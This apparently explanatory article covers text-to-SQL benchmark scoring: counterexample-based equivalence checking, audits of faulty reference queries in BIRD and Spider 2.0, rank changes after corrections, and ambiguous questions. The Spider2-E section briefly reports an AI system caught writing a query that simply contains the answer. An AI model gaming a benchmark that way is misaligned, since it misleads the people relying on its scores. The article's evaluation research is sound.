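All ten systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 with shared counterexamples. The bottom four systems kept their ranks, but the order changed considerably at the top, where neighboring systems are often less than a point apart.

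If SpotIt can't translate a query into conditions, it leaves the query marked correct. On BIRD this affected only 3% to 6% of the queries it examined. Spider 2.0 is harder for SpotIt because its queries more often use functions that rank rows or compare a row with its neighbors, which SpotIt doesn't support. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the ordinary test on 57 of 135 Spider 2.0 questions. SpotIt could translate only about half of those 57 queries and found counterexamples for eight.

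### Whose mistake a counterexample exposes

A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but either could be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 disagreements between CSC-SQL 32B's queries and the reference queries. The reference was wrong in 64% of them, the model was wrong in 26%, and the question had more than one reasonable reading in the other 10%.

One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database records normal levels as `-` or `+-`. The reference tries to exclude both with this condition:

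```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite evaluates the text after OR as a separate condition, which is false, so the reference query excludes only `-` and counts patients with `+-` as abnormal. The model's query correctly excludes both values. On BIRD's database, both queries return 1989-08-28, so the model's query is marked correct. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose level is `+-`. The reference query returns that patient's birth date and the model's query returns nothing, so SpotIt marks the correct query as wrong.

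All ten systems disagreed with this reference. This was one of 36 questions on which every system passed BIRD's comparison but failed SpotIt. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked all 36 and found a faulty reference in 31, an ambiguous question in three and a real mistake by the models in two.

So the fall from 71.32% to 57.82% greatly overstates how many wrong queries BIRD had let through. Those 13.5 points correspond to 207 queries. If the model was at fault in 26% of them, as in the sample, about 54 were false passes, or 3.5 points. With a sample of only 50, anything from about 2 to 5 points is plausible. Most of the other rejected queries were right, and BIRD had marked them correct only because the faulty reference query happened to return the same result on its database.

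The new ranking has the same problem, because a system can gain on other systems by reproducing mistakes in the reference queries. A stricter comparison makes scores more accurate only if the reference queries are correct, and many of BIRD's are not.

### Databases built from the query's own steps

SpotIt needs the model's query before it can search. Developers who publish a benchmark with fixed databases have to build them before anyone knows what queries the models will write. ParSEval, which Chen and colleagues first described in 2025, can work with or without the model's query.

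ParSEval starts from the query plan, the tree of operations (filtering, joining, grouping, sorting) that turns the stored tables into the result. For each operation, it lists the cases that could affect the result: a filter can keep or reject a row, a join can match a row or leave it unmatched, and a group can contain one row or several. ParSEval writes each case as a condition and has a solver fill in small databases until every case it can produce has occurred in at least one of them.

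In Chen and colleagues' example, the reference finds football players under 25 with a rating above 8. ParSEval builds two databases:

| Player | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Abby | age 20, rating 8.5 | age 20, rating 8.5 |
| Burnie | age 26, rating 7.0 | age 24, rating 7.0 |

In the first database, Abby passes both filters and Burnie fails both. In the second, Burnie passes the age filter but has no rating high enough to pass the rating filter. If a model's query omits the rating condition, it returns only Abby on the first database, as the reference query does, but on the second it also returns Burnie.

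Random data is poor at exposing a wrong query when the difference from the correct query isn't tied to a particular value. If the question asks for the players with the highest rating, a model may write a query that sorts the ratings and keeps the first row. This query returns the wrong result only if two or more players share the top rating, which is unlikely in a table of random numbers.

To compare methods, Chen and colleagues went through 1,534 pairs of BIRD references and queries from DAIL-SQL by hand. They judged 979 pairs not to be equivalent and counted how many of these each method caught with six minutes per pair:

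| Method | Share of the 979 pairs caught |
|---|---|
| ParSEval | 91.01% |
| Distilled test suites | 76.30% |
| VeriEQL (bounded search with a solver) | 46.17% |
| SQLSolver (proof of equivalence) | 27.89% |

SpotIt extends VeriEQL to handle dates and many more text functions, so it would probably do better than 46%. VeriEQL and SQLSolver fell short mostly on queries they couldn't process at all. An early version of ParSEval had similar trouble, handling only 49% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues raised this to 98% by setting some values, such as customer numbers whose exact value makes no difference, before calling the solver.

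In that comparison, ParSEval and the test suites could generate data from both the reference query and the model's query. Chen and colleagues also had ParSEval build databases from the reference queries alone, as a benchmark's creators would have to. These databases produced 41 false passes, compared with 180 for BIRD's own databases, even though they take up only 88 megabytes and BIRD's take up 1.7 gigabytes. Many of the 41 came from unnecessary joins. If the model's query uses a table that isn't in the reference, nothing in the reference leads ParSEval to put rows in it.

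A generated database can still be unrealistic. The 2026 version of ParSEval, by Chen and colleagues, lets developers choose what the data must satisfy, including which columns are keys and whether duplicate rows count. Developers can then inspect the rows that made each query fail. In one example, the reference query counts the schools in a county by name and the model's query counts them by code. The generated table has three schools, one without a name, so the reference query returns 2 and the model's query returns 3. A developer can see that the missing name caused the difference and decide whether names can be missing in the real data.

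*SQLoom* (2026) stays closer to real data by making small changes to a sample of the actual database. Its generator copies rows under new key numbers, moves values to the boundary of a condition in the query, and adds linked rows, such as extra orders for a customer. It keeps the changed data only if the database's rules still hold and the two queries now return different results. For example, copying a customer under a new number creates two customers with the same name, which can expose a query that groups by name.

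### When matching results becomes the training reward

Developers also use result matching to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several queries for the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring queries more likely. The usual score is 1 if the query's result matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A widely used method, GRPO, compares each query's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group of $G$ queries:

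$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Training makes a query more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes four queries for the top-customer question on D1. Two are correct, one groups by name and one returns Ben. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $A_i$ is 0.58 for each of the first three queries and −1.73 for the last. Training therefore reinforces the query that merges the two Anas as strongly as each correct query.

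Zhu, Choi and colleagues measured how often wrong queries return the right result. Over 300 training steps of Kimi-K2.6, they gave VeriEQL every query whose result matched. It found a counterexample for 32.8% of them on average. The rate ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% and didn't fall as the model improved. One rewarded query was supposed to average a customer's order totals but averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders happened to contain a single item.

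Faulty references probably explain less of this 32.8% than of SpotIt's disagreements, because experts had checked and corrected the training questions. But the researchers ran VeriEQL in a fairly crude form, treating every column as either a whole number or text. They also don't report running the queries to confirm its counterexamples, which SpotIt does. And VeriEQL searched only databases with up to two rows per table, so it would have missed the query that groups by name, whose error appears only with at least three customers. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

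Their solution was to lower the reward without removing it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ,} \\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL finds a counterexample,} \\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL finds none.} \end{cases}$$

The last line includes queries that VeriEQL can't process or doesn't finish checking within 30 seconds. The researchers kept the penalty small because VeriEQL is unreliable on some queries.

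The effect of the penalty depends on the other rewards in the group. With rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the suspect query, which scores 0.8, gets a value of 0.24, so training makes it somewhat more likely. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, it gets −1.73, the same value a completely wrong answer would get in its place. The penalty therefore discourages suspect queries mainly on questions that the model already tends to get right.

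Zhu, Choi and colleagues also rewrote the training questions that had an empty reference answer, because a query that always returns nothing would have earned the full reward on them. Each rewritten question has at least one row in its answer.

Besides giving suspect queries a lower reward, Zhu, Choi and colleagues penalized the model for skipping required steps in which it explains and checks its use of the supplied notes. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the development questions with corrected references and by 3.8 points on a version in which the questions and notes were also corrected. They don't separate the two effects, so the contribution of the equivalence check is unknown. They scored the finished model by ordinary result matching with one database per question, so its 93.0% can include the same kind of false pass that they penalized in training.

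## Errors in the reference queries

Klopfenstein and colleagues came across faulty reference queries while testing models' queries. Other researchers have deliberately searched BIRD and Spider 2.0 for faulty reference queries.

Suppose the shop's owner asks how many customers have placed an order, and the benchmark's reference is

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders;
```

On D1 the reference query returns 4, the number of orders. The right answer is 3, because customer 1 ordered twice, and a correct query would use `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. A model that writes the correct query gets no point, while a model that forgets DISTINCT gets one. If every customer had placed exactly one order, both queries would return the same number and the error would not affect the score.

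### Three real mistakes

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, sort errors by whether the reference query conflicts with the question, the data or knowledge of the subject. They also count ambiguous questions as errors.

In one Spider 2.0-Snow task, the reference query conflicts with the question. The question asks for a weather summary within 5 kilometers of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for creating a map point takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it searches around a place in northwestern Ukraine.

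Conflicts with the data are harder to see, because the query can look right to anyone who reads only the schema. In BIRD's student club database, one event can have several rows in the budget table. Three reference queries use these rows without adding up their amounts, so an event whose budget is split over many rows can look cheaper than it was.

Jin and colleagues illustrate wrong knowledge of the subject with a question about which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12. According to BIRD's note for this question, grades 1 through 12 means K-12, and the reference query uses the K-12 column, which also counts kindergarten students. This mistake distorts the score less than the other two because the model receives the note too and still gets the point if it follows the note.

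### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and colleagues examined the first version of BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public reference queries. They worked in three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 received the question, any notes, the reference and the schema. It could take up to 30 steps, running test queries on the database as it went, and then wrote a report on each example.
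2. Two of the researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged. They ran test queries of their own and looked up facts about the subject. All four researchers discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. The researchers searched other questions about the same databases for mistakes of the same kind. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty examples that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

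| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples examined | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by the agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 228 | 70 |
| Total with errors | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |
| Conflict with the question | 77 | 37 |
| Conflict with the data | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |

The last four rows add up to more than the totals because one example can have several errors. The agent had found 138 of Arcwise's 161 examples on its own, so the two lists together cover 251 examples. The remaining 12 must have come from the search for similar mistakes. Spider 2.0's high rate is surprising because its own reviewers had already corrected 45% of the examples in one round and 5% in the next.

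The 52.8% includes examples with an ambiguous question or a wrong note, not only those with a wrong reference query. The same group has published two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. According to Zhu and Choi, the version that fixes everything changes 132 references (26.5%), and the version that leaves the questions and notes alone changes 80 (16.1%). Both versions build on Arcwise's fixes, so these counts may leave out references that Arcwise had already corrected. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, Jin and colleagues changed 41 references. The share of references that need changing is therefore probably between a sixth and two fifths, depending partly on whether the question may change too.

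### Why earlier audits found fewer errors

Earlier audits reported lower rates, partly because they looked for fewer kinds of error. According to Zhu and Choi, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) looked for three problems in a subset of BIRD's training questions, and Wretblad and colleagues (2024) looked for ambiguous questions and wrong references in BIRD's financial questions. More recently, *MCI-SQL* (2026), a paper about a text-to-SQL system, corrected 412 development examples in which the question, note and query did not fit together.

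| Audit | What it examined | Examples with errors | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and Rafiei | Some BIRD training questions | 18.2% | Mishandled ties, unclear choice of column, wrong assumptions about the data |
| Wretblad and colleagues | BIRD's financial questions | 15–49%, depending on the database | Ambiguous questions, wrong references |
| Arcwise | 498 Mini-Dev questions | 32.3% | Errors in the question, note or reference |
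| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 development questions | 26.9% | Question, note and reference that don't agree |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 Mini-Dev questions | 52.8% | Conflicts with question, data or subject knowledge; ambiguity |

Jin and colleagues examined the same questions as Arcwise, and both allowed for errors in all three parts, so most of the gap between 32.3% and 52.8% comes from how thoroughly they checked and how strictly they judged. For example, BIRD's description of the schools database labels one column "unuseful". Jin and colleagues queried the data, found that this column separates schools from school districts, and marked five references as wrong for ignoring it. Those references are wrong, but a model that relies on BIRD's description would make the same error.

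Jin and colleagues were just as strict about ages. They count nine questions about patients as errors because each depends on a note instructing the model to subtract the year of birth from the current year. This makes anyone whose birthday is still to come a year too old, but a model that follows the note still passes.

The auditors have also revised some of their own findings. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of the work by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reported errors in 80 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks (66.1%), a count later revised to 76. On five BIRD questions about Formula 1, Jin and colleagues' preprint treated every driver listed as one or more laps behind as having finished the race, while the published paper counts only drivers who covered at least 90% of the winner's distance. Both versions mark the reference queries as wrong, but they differ on the correct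 answer.

So about half of Mini-Dev's examples contain something a careful expert would fix. A smaller share would cause a sensible query to be marked wrong, but none of these audits measured that share.

### Re-scoring 16 systems

To find out how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the note in 17, often more than one of these. For six questions they also added rows to the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have passed. For example, one reference query sorts lap times stored as text to find the slowest lap, which makes 11 minutes count as faster than 2 minutes because 1 comes before 2. They added a lap of just over 11 minutes to expose this mistake.

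They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original questions and on the corrected ones. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with changes between −4 and +19 points. These are some of the largest moves:

| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
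| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. It passed 26 questions that it had failed before, and for 12 of these the researchers had changed only the reference. In 11 of those 12 cases, the query that CHESS had written for the original question already matched the corrected reference, so BIRD had wrongly marked it incorrect. Five of the 12 original references had left out DISTINCT when counting, as the shop's reference above did. For the other 14, the researchers had also changed the question or the note, so CHESS may have benefited from a clearer request as well as a better reference.

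Jin and colleagues measure the reshuffling with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Before correction, the ranking on the 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The rankings on the 100 questions before and after correction correlated at only 0.32.

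### How much of the movement is chance

A sample of 100 questions is small. If a system would answer 70% of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on 100 of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. Many of the systems were much closer together than that. CHESS was seventh with 62%. MAC-SQL, in fourteenth place, improved by 29.3% of its original score, which fits a rise from 58 correct answers to 75. Eight systems therefore lay within about four points of each other before correction, and a small change in score could move one of them several places. GSR fell nine places even though its own score went up slightly.

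Running the systems on the same questions removes part of the uncertainty. Two independent samples of 100 would give a standard error of about 6.5 points for the difference between two scores near 70%. With the same questions, only those on which the mark changes contribute to the error. If a system gains $b$ questions and loses $c$ out of $n$, the standard error of its change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

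CHESS gained 26 questions and rose by 19 points, so it must have lost seven. The standard error of that rise is 5.4 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average system gained 16.4 questions and lost 8.0. Its rise of 8.4 points is much less certain, with a standard error of about 4.9. CodeS gained nine questions and lost 13, and its fall of four points is smaller than the standard error of 4.7.

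The same formula applies when comparing two different systems. If two systems near 70% disagree on 20 of the 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 points instead of 6.5. That is still too large to reliably rank eight systems that score within four points of each other.

Both rankings use the same 100 questions, so chance in selecting the questions cannot explain why the rankings differ. Apart from the corrections, the only other likely cause is that the systems wrote new queries in the second run, which may have had some effect. Jin and colleagues list only four losses for CHESS on corrected questions, so the other three may come from unchanged questions.

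Correcting the references explains only part of the change in the ranking. When people corrected only the references and left the questions and notes as they were, the ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking after full correction.

It is less clear whether the new order would hold on other questions. With only 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. Zhu and Choi's later tests on the 498 corrected Mini-Dev questions offer a partial check. With only the references corrected, GenaSQL still led Contextual-SQL, 81.7% to 75.1%. But OpenSearch-SQL, which had fallen to eleventh place in the smaller test, scored highest of the five existing systems they tested, at 82.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because they had given GenaSQL and OpenSearch-SQL a newer model, GPT-5.2. There is strong evidence that correcting a benchmark can change scores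 by far more than the gaps between neighboring systems, but much weaker evidence for any particular system's new rank.

### How the better model can rank lower

Wrong reference queries can change the ranking of models when some models repeat the annotators' mistakes more often than others. The ranking would stay the same if the wrong references lowered every model's score by the same amount.

Let $f$ be the share of questions with a flawed reference, $s$ the share of sound questions that a model gets right, and $r$ the share of flawed questions on which it makes the same mistake as the annotator. If a correct query never matches a flawed reference, the model's score is

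$$(1-f)\,s + f\,r.$$

Suppose 30% of the references are flawed. Model A is more accurate on the sound questions, but model B often makes the annotator's mistake on the flawed ones:

| | Sound questions | Repeats the mistake on flawed questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645 |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.710 |

Model B scores 6.5 points higher than Model A. But B is wrong on at least half of the flawed questions, so its true accuracy is at most 71%. If A does as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect model would score 70% and also rank below B.

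B overtakes A when its extra points on flawed questions outweigh what it loses on sound ones:

$$f\,(r_B - r_A) > (1-f)\,(s_A - s_B).$$

With these numbers, that happens once more than about 18% of the references return a wrong result on the test database. Flawed references often return the right result anyway, as the shop's would if nobody had ordered twice, and those don't count towards the 18%.

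Two of the 100 questions that Jin and colleagues corrected show the same effect. The original reference queries for both left DISTINCT out of a count. CodeS also left it out and was marked correct on both, while CHESS included it and was marked wrong. The corrections reversed all four marks.

### Errors in the training data

Models can learn the annotators' mistakes from BIRD's training questions. Zhu and Choi had experts correct a random sample of 2,500 of these questions, so the sample can be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. One expert examined each example before reading a model's report, and a second expert then examined both the example and the proposed correction. Other experts settled disagreements.

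They corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes. Overall, 61.1% of the examples had at least one error. Some of the mistakes are obvious. For a question about tweets with over 1,000 likes, the reference query selects tweets with more than 10. Another question asks for the five products that customers ordered in the largest quantities, but the reference query sorts by the number of units in stock, using a column that doesn't exist in that table.

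The experts' standard was strict here too. If a question asked for the movie with the most ratings, they required a query that returned every movie tied for first place. But they also required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, so this count leaves out harmless differences in wording. Of their first proposed corrections, 16.2% failed the next check.

This audit also suggests that the error count for Mini-Dev may be too low. The model that flagged errors in the training questions found only 24.5% of the errors the experts eventually confirmed. Jin and colleagues used a similar model on Mini-Dev and read only the examples it flagged and others with similar mistakes.

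To measure how the errors affect training, Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6 separately on corrected examples and on BIRD's original data, then tested it on Mini-Dev with corrected references. Training on the corrected examples raised its accuracy by 7.2 points, while training on the original data lowered it by 7.0 points, despite providing 3.8 times as many examples. One model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 questions that needed it. In the slides *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang reports a drop of about 5% in a smaller experiment with 164 training questions, but the test had only 91 questions, so the drop amounts to about five answers.

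The same group corrected the training data and part of the test data, so its model may have gained partly by learning the group's own conventions, such as how to treat ties. This can't be the whole explanation, because another model, Qwen3-235B, also improved on questions whose reference queries were written by other people. It scored 11.8 points higher on Spider 2.0's SQLite questions after training on the corrected data than after training on the original data.

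### References that go out of date

A correct reference can also become wrong later if the data changes. BIRD avoids this because its databases don't change. But Spider 2.0 compares the model's result with a stored table, which can become outdated because some of its databases are live.

Suppose someone stored "Ana" as the shop's top customer by spending when the data was D1. If the live data has since changed to D2, a correct query now returns "Ben" and is marked wrong.

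Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* describes how common this is. The company ran a system on Spider 2.0-Snow and examined all 32 cases in which the result didn't exactly match the stored answer:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 |
| Snowflake could not reproduce the original query's behavior | 5 |
| The database was no longer available | 3 |
| The system's query was wrong | 4 |

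Most of the changes in the data were small. For example, a count of users went from 465 to 467, and a home price figure from 6.55 to 6.8. Some datasets keep only recent records, so a query about an older period now returns nothing. The second row of the table exists because many tasks come from BigQuery, which has functions that Snowflake lacks.

Emergence AI was judging its own system's failures, and some of its explanations may be wrong. In one case, the result for an Ethereum balance had the wrong sign. The company attributes this to a change in the data, but a mistake in the query could also reverse the sign. Still, if the company is right about even half of the 20 cases, correct queries are losing points for reasons unrelated to the model, and the number of such queries can grow each month.

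Emergence AI's modified benchmark, Spider2-E, removes 23 of the original 547 tasks, leaving 524. The number removed matches the 20 tasks with changed data plus the three without a database. Spider2-E also corrects some reference queries and rejects any query that simply contains the answer, which the company once caught its own system writing. Removing tasks fixes the problem only for now, since other live data can change later. Storing a fixed copy of the data with the benchmark, which the company also recommends, would last longer.

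### What the maintainers have corrected

BIRD's maintainers have asked users to report errors since 2023 and have released several corrections. In September 2023 they published a cleaner development set, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%, according to BIRD's site. They updated Mini-Dev in July 2025, so the 52.8% applies to an earlier version.

The largest revision came on November 6, 2025. A team led by five doctoral researchers reviewed every development question and corrected questions, notes and queries. In the announcement, BIRD's maintainers don't dispute the audits, and they thank Arcwise for its suggestions. But they say some ambiguity is inherent in natural language, and they plan a test in which models can ask for clarification.

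*SALUS* (2026), a paper on finding benchmark errors automatically, compared this revision with an earlier version. BIRD had changed 475 references, almost a third of the set. In 109 cases, the new reference returned a different result although the question and the note had stayed the same, and a manual check found that the old reference was wrong in all 109. A correct query would have failed on these questions, which make up 7.1% of the development set. The true share is higher, because this count leaves out questions whose wording or note also changed and any errors that the revision missed.

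Researchers have been slow to adopt the new version. *Memo-SQL* (2026) still reports its main results on the old development set, because earlier systems have no published scores on the new one. The announcement covers only the development questions, but BIRD's leaderboard ranks systems on a hidden test set that outsiders can't check.

XLANG Lab, which maintains Spider 2.0, updated the benchmark's reference queries on October 29, 2025, two months after the version that Jin and colleagues audited. The lab says it also fixed a problem in the scoring program and recalculated the affected scores on its leaderboard. It continues to check the scoring and warns that published scores may change slightly.

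## Questions with more than one reasonable reading

The question "Who is our top customer?" has two sensible readings, so a benchmark's maintainers can't resolve the ambiguity by correcting the reference query, as they could correct one that counts the same customer twice.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Often a word in the question fits more than one column. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, give the example "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?" The database may store seats and standing places separately:

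```sql
SELECT seating_capacity FROM arenas WHERE name = 'O2 Arena';

SELECT standing_capacity FROM arenas WHERE name = 'O2 Arena';
```

A word in a question can also match columns in more than one table. One BIRD question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, and Jin and colleagues point out that both the patient and examination tables have a diagnosis column.

Words like "each" and "every" have an unclear scope. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *A Benchmark for Parsing Ambiguous Questions into Database Queries*, use the question "What activities does each gym offer?" The person asking may want every gym's own list of classes, or only the classes that all the gyms have in common:

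```sql
SELECT g.Name, c.Name
FROM Gyms AS g
JOIN Gyms_Classes AS gc ON gc.GymID = g.ID
JOIN Classes AS c ON c.ID = gc.ClassID;

SELECT c.Name
FROM Classes AS c
JOIN Gyms_Classes AS gc ON gc.ClassID = c.ID
GROUP BY c.ID, c.Name
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gc.GymID) = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Gyms);
```

A modifier can attach to one noun or to two. In "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", also from Saparina and Lapata, the contract may or may not apply to the writers. UNION combines the two lists of names:

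```sql
SELECT s.Name FROM Screenwriters AS s WHERE s.Contract = 'Work-for-Hire'
UNION
SELECT e.Name FROM Editors AS e WHERE e.Contract = 'Work-for-Hire';

SELECT s.Name FROM Screenwriters AS s
UNION
SELECT e.Name FROM Editors AS e WHERE e.Contract = 'Work-for-Hire';
```

"Top" is a vague term, and so is "recent". If the shop's `orders` table had a date column, "Show me our recent orders" could mean the last 30 days or the last ten orders:

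```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_date >= DATE('now', '-30 days');

SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY order_date DESC LIMIT 10;
```

Many questions don't specify the columns or format of the answer. For "List the names of all the people", a query can return first and last names in two columns or join them into one:

```sql
SELECT firstname, lastname FROM Person;

SELECT firstname || ' ' || lastname FROM Person;
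```

Finally, it may be unclear whether the user wants every row or only the distinct values. "What ages do people have?" fits both of these:

```sql
SELECT age FROM Person;

SELECT DISTINCT age FROM Person;
```

The last two examples come from *Fundamental Challenges*, by Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas. The paper lists four more queries for the question about ages, which leave out people with no recorded age, include a count of people of each age, or do both. It also reports that 151 reference queries in Spider's test set (about 7%) use DISTINCT in a simple list of columns, although very few of the corresponding questions ask for unique values.

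### Ambiguous language and missing information

A colleague who knew the database perfectly would still have to ask what these questions meant. Other questions look ambiguous only because the model hasn't seen enough of the data. Renggli and colleagues describe a table of people with a one-letter column called `active`. It can hold T for true, F for false or S for suspended, but the schema describes it only as a single character with T as the default. Someone asks for the first names of inactive people. The model might reasonably write any of these conditions:

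```sql
WHERE active = 'N'

WHERE active = 'F'

WHERE active != 'T'
```

The data shows that `active = 'N'` is wrong, because no row contains that letter. But it doesn't show whether suspended people count as inactive, and only the person asking knows. The condition `active != 'T'` includes them, while `active = 'F'` leaves them out.

Scoring should treat these two problems differently. If the model can run trial queries, or the benchmark lists the permitted values, `active = 'N'` is a mistake. If the model is given only the schema, the benchmark's description of the data is mostly at fault and should be improved. In either case, scoring should not accept `active = 'N'` as another valid reading, because it returns nobody.

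### How common it is

Jin and colleagues classified 78 of the 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples in their audit (15.7%) as ambiguous or underspecified, and 18 of the 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (14.9%). They put an example in this category if its reasonable readings gave different results on the benchmark's own database, or if the question left the form of the output unclear. By this rule, the top-customer question is ambiguous on D2 but not on D1.

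Seven of the 18 Spider 2.0-Snow cases concern only the output format. The scoring program fails any query that doesn't remove quotation marks from the values, but this requirement isn't in the questions. Without those seven, the rate would be about 9%.

Other counts differ widely because they use different rules. Bhaskar and colleagues cite two of them. Hazoom and colleagues (2021) found that up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database were underspecified, and Wang and colleagues (2022) found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries.

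In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) took 102 questions from Spider's development set on which two systems had both scored zero. One was DIN-SQL, which used GPT-4, and the other was T5 with PICARD, a smaller model trained on Spider. Two annotators judged the systems' queries and the reference queries without knowing which was which. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their labels. They still disagreed on four questions afterward.

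| Source of the query | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 81.6% |
| Reference | 67.3% |
| T5 with PICARD | 25.5% |

These percentages correspond to 80, 66 and 25 of the 98 undisputed questions. So the annotators judged GPT-4's queries correct more often than the references, even though the benchmark had given GPT-4 no points on these questions. One Spider question asks for the names of car makers with more than three models. A model's query returned full names, such as "Ford Motor Company", while the reference returned "Ford".

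Pourreza and Rafiei did the annotation themselves and had also developed DIN-SQL, so they may have recognized its style. The sample also leaves out every question that either system passed. Still, if all 80 judgments are right, DIN-SQL's score on the 1,034 development questions should have been almost eight points higher. Some of that gain comes from references that were plainly wrong rather than from ambiguity.

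When values tie, it can also be unclear whether a question calls for one row or all the tied rows. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 20.9% of BIRD's development reference queries have a form that can return an arbitrary row or order when values tie. Most of these cause no trouble on the actual data. When they rewrote 252 of them, mainly to return every tied row, about 48 gave a different result. The 18.2% they report for BIRD's training questions is also based on query form, so it doesn't measure how many of those questions ties actually affect.

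### AmbiQT and AMBROSIA

AmbiQT is one of two benchmarks that supply a reference query for each reading of an ambiguous question. It has 3,046 questions with two readings each. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by keeping Spider's questions and changing the databases. To make a column ambiguous, they replaced it with two columns whose names were synonyms proposed by ChatGPT, and they did the same with tables. For join ambiguity, they copied a column into a new table, so that a query could read it from the old table or join to the new one. They also added tables of precomputed sums and averages, so that a query could either look up an average or calculate it.

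Each system returns five queries per question. One measure checks whether at least one of the two readings is among them, and the other, coverage, checks whether both are. ChatGPT's scores from 2023 appear below beside those of LogicalBeam, Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, which varies the structure of the query before filling in the names:

| Ambiguity | Questions | ChatGPT, either | ChatGPT, both | LogicalBeam, either | LogicalBeam, both |
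|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 1,240 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 66.6% | 28.0% |
| Table | 1,417 | 55.7% | 37.3% | 67.3% | 42.6% |
| Join | 288 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 87.2% | 59.4% |
| Ready-made aggregate | 101 | 57.4% | 8.9% | 64.4% | 24.8% |

The usual problem was that a system's five queries were small variations on its favorite one.

Saparina and Lapata object that databases altered like this are unrealistic, because no sensible designer would keep identical tables of scriptwriters and screenwriters. The duplication also makes coverage less meaningful, because if the copies agree, both queries return the same result and the user loses nothing when the model finds only one of them.

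The AMBROSIA benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions and 846 databases built to support them. For questions with ambiguous scope, the researchers had a language model propose pairs such as gyms and classes, with at least one class that several gyms share. The model then wrote the tables and rows, and the researchers removed unnatural ones. Crowd workers with SQL experience wrote the ambiguous questions and a clear rewording for each reading.

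For the third type, vagueness, the workers saw a simplified database. For example, a worker shown a single table of banking institutions could ask "Who issued CD Special?" The researchers then restored the original tables for banks and branches, so the answer could be the bank, the branch or both. Vague questions have two or three readings, and scope and attachment questions have two. Saparina and Lapata checked that the readings of each question returned different, nonempty results. They excluded questions that are unclear only about the output columns.

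Let $G$ be the set of results that the reference queries return for a question, and $P$ the set that the model's queries return. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|P|}.$$

AllFound, the coverage measure, is the share of ambiguous questions on which a model's recall is 1. For the top-customer question on D2, $G$ contains Ben and Ana. A model that submits only the spending query has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, so the question doesn't count toward its AllFound score.

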